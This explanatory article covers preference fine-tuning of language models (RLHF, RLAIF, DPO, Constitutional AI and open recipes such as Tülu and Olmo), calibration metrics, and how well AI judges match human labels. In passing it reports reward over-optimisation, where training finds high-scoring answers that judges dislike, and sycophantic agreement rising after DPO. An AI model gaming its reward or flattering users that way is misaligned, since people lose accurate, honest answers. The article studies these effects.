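# How fine-tuning on simulated preference feedback changes a base language model's behaviour and calibration

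## What are a base model, preference feedback and calibration?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. People made these judgements for the early systems, but now another language model often makes them. These model-made judgements are called simulated preferences.

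The further training changes what the model writes and can also change its calibration, which is the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Base models, which have not had this training, tend to be calibrated, and assistants are often less so. Researchers usually attribute the difference to "human feedback", but much of the open evidence comes from models trained on AI-made labels, so it helps to check who or what supplied the labels in each study.

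### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To make a base model, developers take a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the network until it gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole passage as a product of these steps:

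$$p(s) = \prod_{t} p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(s)$, which is larger when the network gives low probability to the tokens the writer used. To generate text, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

Nothing in that procedure requires the model to answer a question. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with a question about the capital of Germany and then one about Italy. This is a sensible prediction, since many web pages are lists of quiz questions. Lambert also prints real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, which was given the opening of a sentence about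 who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, continued with the governor of Florida, and then produced calendar entries and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Both models produced the right name. Cases like this motivate the elicitation view of tuning, Lambert's term for the idea that the base model already has the ability and tuning draws it out in a usable form. Lambert now thinks this view fits light tuning better than the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

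### From example answers to preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later work follows or varies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They hired 40 people as contractors to supply the labels.

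Supervised tuning (SFT) comes first. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the results. This stage uses the same next-token loss as before, but on different data. As Lambert explains, developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. They also wrap each message in special markers that show whose turn it is, which teach the model where an answer begins and where it should end.

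Supervised tuning needs somebody to write good answers, which is slow and expensive. For tone, politeness or creativity, there may be no single good answer. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is the reason for using preference pairs, each of which contains two answers to one instruction and a label for the better one. Their example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't record whether that was for the correct name, the fuller sentence or the caveat.

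Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave many such pairs. A language model, called the judge model, can read the two answers and return the label instead of a person. The procedure is then called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) rather than RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The training steps after labelling are the same for both.

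### The reward model and PPO

Reinforcement learning needs a number to raise, and a pile of pairwise choices isn't a number. The reward model supplies one. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and fit it to the preference pairs. To do this they need an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It puts the probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ at

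$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward score. In words, the chance that one answer wins depends only on how far its score lies above the other's. Equal scores mean 50%. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Fitting the model means choosing scores under which the labels in the dataset come out as probable as possible. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right; it is an assumption that makes the fitting easy, and nobody derived it from how people or judge models choose.

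The reinforcement learning step uses prompts without any answers, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. There is an obvious danger here. The reward model is only an estimate of what the judges like, and hard enough training against it will turn up answers with high scores that judges dislike. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the full objective is

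$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In this formula $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from which training began, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average, over answers sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under that model than under the frozen copy. Training therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ for each unit of divergence. For a single answer that has become ten times as probable, the penalty is $\beta \times \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it began, while a small one lets it move further.

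The recipe spread because InstructGPT succeeded. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3 at the same size. This figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred to that of a fixed comparison model. Contractors who had labelled none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

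### DPO

PPO is awkward to run. It keeps several networks in play at once and has to generate fresh text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to aim at the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with this loss for each pair:

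$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. Each fraction is the model's current probability of giving an answer divided by the frozen starting model's probability of giving it. The logarithm of that fraction, times $\beta$, replaces the reward score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, with each measured against its starting value.

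At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is then $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139$, and the loss drops to 0.626. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the updates give most weight to the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. They report that a version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

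Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, as Lambert describes it, used about a million examples for supervised tuning, most of them machine-written, then about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. Leading laboratories in 2026 use many more rounds of training, and some train specialist models and merge their skills into one model. A finished assistant therefore differs from its base model for several reasons. To attribute a change to preference training, a study has to measure the model before and after that stage, but a fair number of studies have only the finished model.

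### Measuring calibration

The definition that most current work uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who studied image and document classifiers. Confidence is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. Overconfidence is confidence that is on average higher than accuracy. It can get worse while a model gets better at its task. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an old design with a much deeper modern one. The modern network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, where the old network's confidence had matched.

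No finite test can check the definition exactly, because hardly any two answers share the same confidence, so researchers group answers by confidence, for instance into ten bins from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence in it. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Weather forecasters called calibration "reliability", as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a bin of five answers can look as important as a bin of five thousand.

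Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the sizes back in and reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

The ECE is the sum over bins of the gap between accuracy and average confidence, with each bin $b$ weighted by its share of all $N$ answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers confidence 0.9 and gets 45 of those right (75%), so the gap is 0.15. It gives the other 40 confidence 0.6 and gets 24 of those right (60%), so the gap is 0. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

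Confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that answers four-option questions at random and always reports 25% confidence is right a quarter of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, yet gives right and wrong answers the same score.

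The Brier score catches some of this. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The table gives both measures for the model with 100 questions, for two ways of changing its confidence without touching its answers, and for the random guesser.

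| Case | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 69% | 0.09 | 0.222 |
| Same answers, with 0.9 lowered to 0.75 | 69% | 0 | 0.209 |
| Same answers, all at 0.69 | 69% | 0 | 0.214 |
| Random guesses, all at 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 0.188 |

The last three rows of the table have the same ECE. The Brier score ranks confidences of 0.75 and 0.6 above a flat 0.69, because the higher confidence goes to the group with more right answers. But the random guesser has the best Brier score in the table, because most of its answers are wrong and a confidence of 0.25 predicts that fairly well. The Brier score is a fair way to compare two sets of confidences in the same answers, but it can mislead when comparing models that differ in accuracy.

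ECE has the same problem. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. If the model is overconfident, its ECE is $q - a$, which shrinks as accuracy rises even though confidence stays the same. In the paper's experiments, differences in accuracy between two models had a correlation of −0.67 with differences in ECE, and controlling for accuracy often reversed which model looked better calibrated. This matters when comparing a base model with its tuned version, since tuning can change accuracy as well as confidence.

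For this reason, many studies also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The random guesser scores 0.5, the value for no information, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, it does not measure overconfidence. A model could give 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one and still have a perfect AUROC.

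### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of this assumes that each answer comes with a confidence. An image classifier outputs one directly, but with a language model the researcher has to choose how to get it, usually in one of three ways.

Token probability is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this may be a single token, the letter of the option. Zhu and colleagues measured it this way on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They put five solved examples before each question so that the model would reply with a letter, which a base model might otherwise not do. Longer answers are harder to score because the product of the token probabilities gets smaller with every extra token. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on length. Even then, the score covers only one wording of the answer.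 If a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the probability of each wording is lower than the total probability the model gives to that answer.

Sampling agreement avoids that problem. The researcher puts the same question to the model many times, with random sampling, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 40 of 50 samples choose option B, the confidence is 0.8. With four options, the share can't go below a quarter. A more serious limitation is that a model can repeat the same mistake consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89, but its majority answer was right 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement and was slightly more accurate.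 Ding notes that preference training could cause this pattern but doesn't identify the cause, and there is no way to isolate the effect of the labels in a finished commercial model.

Stated confidence is what the model writes, in words or as a number, when asked how sure it is. It takes one extra line of output and works even when a company hides token probabilities. Because it is generated text, anything that changes how a model writes may change it. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the token probability of "true".

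These readings can disagree for the same model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, which it describes as fine-tuned with human feedback. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the ECE. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports the opposite for exam questions in African languages, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability 0.429. In English the two were about equal.

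Which confidence signal scores better can also depend on the measure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares signals on the same 842 questions, with a base rate of 28%. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence stayed close to the base rate, which keeps ECE low, as it does for the random guesser, but gives little information about whether any particular answer is correct.

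A model's measured confidence in the same answer can change greatly with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open instruction-tuned models, as released, on four question sets, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the text before them. The answers' average token-probability score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the prompt also changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the five models, where it was statistically clear in 11 combinations, compared with 19 for the tuned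 models. The measured calibration gap between a base model and its tuned version may therefore depend partly on the prompt used.

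## How does a language model stand in for a human judge?

A human judge labels a preference pair by reading two answers and picking one. For a language model to do the same job, a program has to present the choice in a prompt and convert the model's output into a label for training. Developers do this in several ways, and some build preference pairs without having any model judge the answers.

### Making one label

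In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2 Large as the judge. This Google model had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, and one of its tasks was to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt first describes the task, sometimes with criteria such as accuracy and coverage, and may then give a few solved examples. The post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, come next. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token is a digit.

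The program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. If "1" has probability 0.56 and "2" has 0.24, they become 0.70 and 0.30. A simpler method is to let the model write a sentence such as "The first response is better" and extract the choice from the text, but this loses how close the decision was.

The judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a preference. In this version, Lee and colleagues first ask the model to explain which summary is better, then add the explanation to the prompt and read the two probabilities. According to Lambert, developers now more often have the judge write its reasoning followed by its answer.

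The order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Lee and colleagues showed each pair both ways round, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. They therefore run every pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Suppose the judge compares summaries A and B and the two orders disagree:

| Order shown | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Share for A | Share for B |
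|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B first, A second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | | | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The judge chose whichever summary came first, so its verdicts contradict each other. A comes out slightly ahead because the judge gave A a higher probability when A came first than it gave B when B came first. A soft label keeps the probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, while a hard label records only that A won, which makes this pair look the same as one where the judge gave A 0.99 in both orders.

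The choice between soft and hard labels matters when a reward model learns from them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, fits a soft label of 0.55 exactly, and a larger gap makes the fit worse. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The standard DPO loss needs one winner and one loser for each pair, so it cannot use the 0.55.

### Constitutional AI

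Anthropic made the earliest documented large-scale use of AI labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with 16 short principles, the "constitution", which they say they selected in an ad hoc way for research. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

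The first stage produces examples for supervised tuning. It starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in that answer, and it replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They next prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking. The program repeats this for four rounds, drawing a principle at random each time. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

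In the second stage, the newly tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model compares them. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the answers as options (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets. The paper introduced the term RLAIF, but people supplied all of its helpfulness labels.

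The judge was normally a base model. Soft labels made from its token probabilities worked much better than hard labels. A check on separate test comparisons found that the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why the soft labels worked better.

They also tried having the helpful assistant judge by reasoning step by step, because it wrote better reasoning than the base model. Reasoning made large models more accurate at picking the better answer, but it usually ended by naming a choice, so the resulting probabilities were close to 0% or 100% even in difficult cases. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and limiting them to 40–60% helped more, so the main experiments used the narrower range.

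Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.98 corresponds to a score gap of 3.9, and limiting that label to 0.60 reduces the gap to 0.4. But if almost every raw probability is extreme, almost every label becomes either 0.4 or 0.6, and close cases get the same labels as clear ones. Bai and colleagues report only qualitative impressions of how the label types compare, without figures.

### Scoring several answers

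Constitutional AI labels one pair of answers at a time, on one kind of question. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to give open-source developers a large, varied dataset for general assistants. For each of 63,967 instructions, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17 to write answers. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a judge's scores would not just reflect one family's style.

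The judge, GPT-4, received each instruction with all four answers and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant and asked for a short rationale. Scoring the four answers together was meant to keep the scoring consistent, since separate requests can produce stricter or more lenient scores by chance. The dataset yields about 340,000 preference pairs.

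The honesty score is directly relevant to calibration because it covers whether an answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty. For some of the instructions, a reference answer was available to check this against. But the four scores are usually then averaged into one, which leaves honesty with a quarter of the weight. A correct answer that expresses far too much certainty might score 2 for honesty and 5 for everything else. Its average would be 4.25, higher than that of an answer that scores 4 on all four aspects.

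*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's assistant, adapts this procedure with GPT-4o as the judge. The answer with the highest average score becomes the preferred one, and the program picks the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The pair doesn't record the size of the difference, so 4.25 against 4.0 produces the same kind of pair as 4.25 against 1.5. The final datasets held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model, well below the round figure of one million that Lambert gives.

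The Tülu team also tested whether the choice of judge mattered. They had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, to 57.3, with GPT-4o. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, chat and safety, but not calibration, so the choice of judge could still have affected the trained models' confidence.

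### Pairs without a judge

A developer can also generate pairs in which one answer is meant to be better. In reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), which Kevin Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, the same model answers a request under two different prompts. One prompt encourages a desired quality, such as harmlessness, and the other encourages its opposite. The answer to the first prompt is automatically labelled "preferred", and the developer trains a reward model on the pairs in the usual way. Two answers to an identical prompt are often so alike that a judge's choice between them is little better than a guess, and the contrasting prompts make the answers differ more. However, nobody checks individual pairs, so a label may be wrong if the model doesn't follow the prompts.

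Tülu 3 uses a related method for nearly 20,000 of its pairs. GPT-4o rewrites an instruction to relax one requirement. For instance, if the original asks for a three-line poem without the letter "e", the rewrite might allow the letter. An answer to the relaxed instruction serves as the rejected answer to the original.

The contrast can also come from two different models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of the preferred answer. Its recipe for tuning an 8-billion-parameter model used no model above 3 billion parameters to write or label the answers, and performed nearly as well as a recipe that relied on much stronger models.

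*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of models, applies the idea on a large scale. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Further supervised tuning of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the preferred answers alone lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5. Those answers were no longer good enough to imitate, but they were still useful when paired with worse ones, and DPO on the pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

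*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that preference pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B underperformed when used to tune a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. How the pairs are made can also affect behaviour that benchmarks miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how readily models agree with a user's stated view. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of agreement more than doubled after DPO. It was higher after training on the Qwen pairs alone than after training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

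### Scores during training

In all of these designs, the labelling ends before reinforcement learning or DPO begins. A reward model trained on labels for answers from the starting model, or from other models, becomes less reliable as training changes how the language model writes. Lee and colleagues avoid this with a method they call direct RLAIF, in which the judge replaces the reward model and scores each new answer during training.

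The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the program reads the probability of each possible score. The reward is the probability-weighted average,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

which the program then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives probability 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1. Two answers that would both get a 7 in text can therefore receive slightly different rewards.

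For summaries, Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with a reward model trained on labels from the same judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with direct scoring in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length. But direct scoring runs the judge on every answer generated during training, rather than once over a fixed dataset, so using a very large judge takes a lot of compute.

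In their experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the model in training began as identical copies of one network. The judge stayed fixed while the other copy learned from its scores, and evaluators preferred the result to the starting model in 66% of comparisons. A model can evidently rate answers well enough to improve on its own usual output. But the judge has no outside source of facts, so if it has learned something false, it may give a high score to an answer that repeats the mistake.

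Newer training methods often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert describes a method in which a language model reads a science question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. Essential facts count for more than style, and common mistakes have negative weights. Another model scores answers against the list during reinforcement learning. This extends direct scoring to questions that no program can mark, and Lambert cites improvements in scientific reasoning and factuality.

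### Replacing people or imitating them

Most of this work aims to train a better model more cheaply by replacing human labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. For this purpose, the labels don't need to resemble human ones in every respect, and a judge that avoids people's careless mistakes is better than one that copies them.

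The judge can also be very small. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with at most half a billion parameters on a portion of an existing set of human labels and used them to label the rest. Each new pair is weighted in training by the judge's confidence. If $p$ is the probability the judge gives its preferred answer, the weight is $2(p - 0.5)$, so a pair at 0.55 has a weight of 0.1 and a pair at 0.95 has a weight of 0.9. With 30% of the human labels, this method beat training on all of them, and 20% was also enough. A separate reward model, not people, did the evaluation, and each result comes from a single run. The method also depends on a judge whose confidence varies with the difficulty of the pair, so it would do little with the step-by-step judge in Constitutional AI, which was almost always sure.

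Other researchers want to imitate human labels so that they can study training methods without paying people to label data. The simulated labels must reproduce human mistakes and disagreements, so AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Stanford researchers released in 2023, uses a varied pool of simulated annotators. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a judge that always picks A may be a good replacement for human judges, but a good imitation should pick B about 30% of the time. Otherwise, a training method that handles inconsistent labels badly will look better in the simulation than it would with real people.

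Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. A judge with a consistent bias repeats the same mistake, and a model trained on its labels can learn that mistake as easily as anything else in them. Results from AI labels may therefore not carry over to human labels, even with the same training algorithm.

### Who uses AI labels now

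Lambert's textbook, in its edition of November 2026, calls RLAIF a default method in the research literature. The recipes described above got their labels from these sources:

| Recipe | Source of preference labels |
|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | A language model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness |
| UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 (*Tulu 3*) | GPT-4o, plus pairs from relaxed instructions |
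| Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version (*Olmo 3*) | No judge: Qwen3 32B answers preferred to Qwen3 0.6B answers |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version (*Olmo 3*) | About half from the two Qwen models without a judge, about half from a GPT judge |

For the chat version, the Olmo team first tried to modernise the UltraFeedback procedure by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. The resulting model was no better than one trained on the older Olmo 2 data, and sometimes worse. The team suspects that the new answers were all so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. They fixed this by always including answers from weaker models and using the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs worked better than using either alone. The pairs used to train a current open model may therefore include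 few close calls on which people would disagree.

Olmo 3 also receives AI feedback during reinforcement learning. Programs check the answers to mathematics and coding tasks, but for open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Attributing a change in Olmo 3's behaviour to AI labels requires considering both stages.

Commercial developers publish less about their methods. According to Lambert, Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, with an updated constitution, to train its Claude models. NVIDIA combines feedback from language models with human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI. Lambert also says that much of the industry regards its human data as a major technical advantage, so the open recipes, which use almost entirely AI-made labels, may not be typical of the commercial assistants most people use.

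## How closely do simulated preferences match human ones?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so no judge model can match all of them. Whether 65% or 85% agreement is good depends partly on whose labels the judge has to match and how often people agree with each other.

### Agreement when people disagree

Suppose that for every pair of answers in a dataset, 70% of people prefer the same answer. Two people drawn at random agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, so they agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A judge that always chooses the popular answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

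Many studies instead compare the judge with a majority vote, often of three people. If each person has a 70% chance of choosing the popular answer, that answer wins a three-person vote with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$, so the same judge, which always chooses it, matches the vote 78% of the time. A fourth person would match the vote 61% of the time.

| | Agreement with one person | Agreement with a majority of three |
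|---|---|---|
| Another person | 58% | 61% |
| Judge that always picks the popular answer | 70% | 78% |

Comparing a judge's agreement with the human majority to the rate at which two people agree is misleading, because individual people sometimes take the minority side. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports both figures for choosing the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56% of the time, and the judge matched the majority 72% of the time, but some of that lead comes from the change of reference. It is fairer to compare the judge with a person left out of the vote. In AlpacaFarm, simulated annotators matched the human majority 65% of the time, and a left-out person matched it 66% of the time.

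Raw agreement also depends on how lopsided the labels are. If two raters each favour one model's answers in 80% of pairs, they will agree in 68% of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$) even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if their choices were unrelated, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5 when both raters choose each side half the time, but only 0.22 in the lopsided case.

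With a clear rubric, judge models can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge model decided whether responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with people in 86.7% of cases (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other in 88.9% (κ = 0.76). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used finer categories for what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between judge and person and 0.54 between two people, which suggests the categories were hard for anyone to apply.

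A judge can also agree more with one person than with another. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly responses endorsed limits on human rights. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one graduate student 80% of the time and as another 62% of the time, while the two students matched each other 56% of the time. In all three of these studies, though, the labels were for single responses, and a choice between two good answers leaves more room for taste.

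### Agreement on preferences

The best-known figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. Papers still cite this result as evidence that strong judges reach over 80% agreement. But these figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice among three options. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models, from 70% for closely matched ones to nearly 100%.

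Newer judges do about as well on MT-Bench. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and found raw agreement of 79–85% without ties. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but this can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably arises because kappa includes ties and the raw figure doesn't.

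Agreement with these votes has therefore barely changed in three years of progress in language models, perhaps because the votes are inconsistent. Judges differ much more in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues found kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o, which labelled pairs for Tülu 3, scored 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. On MT-Bench, however, the two were close (0.45 and 0.49).

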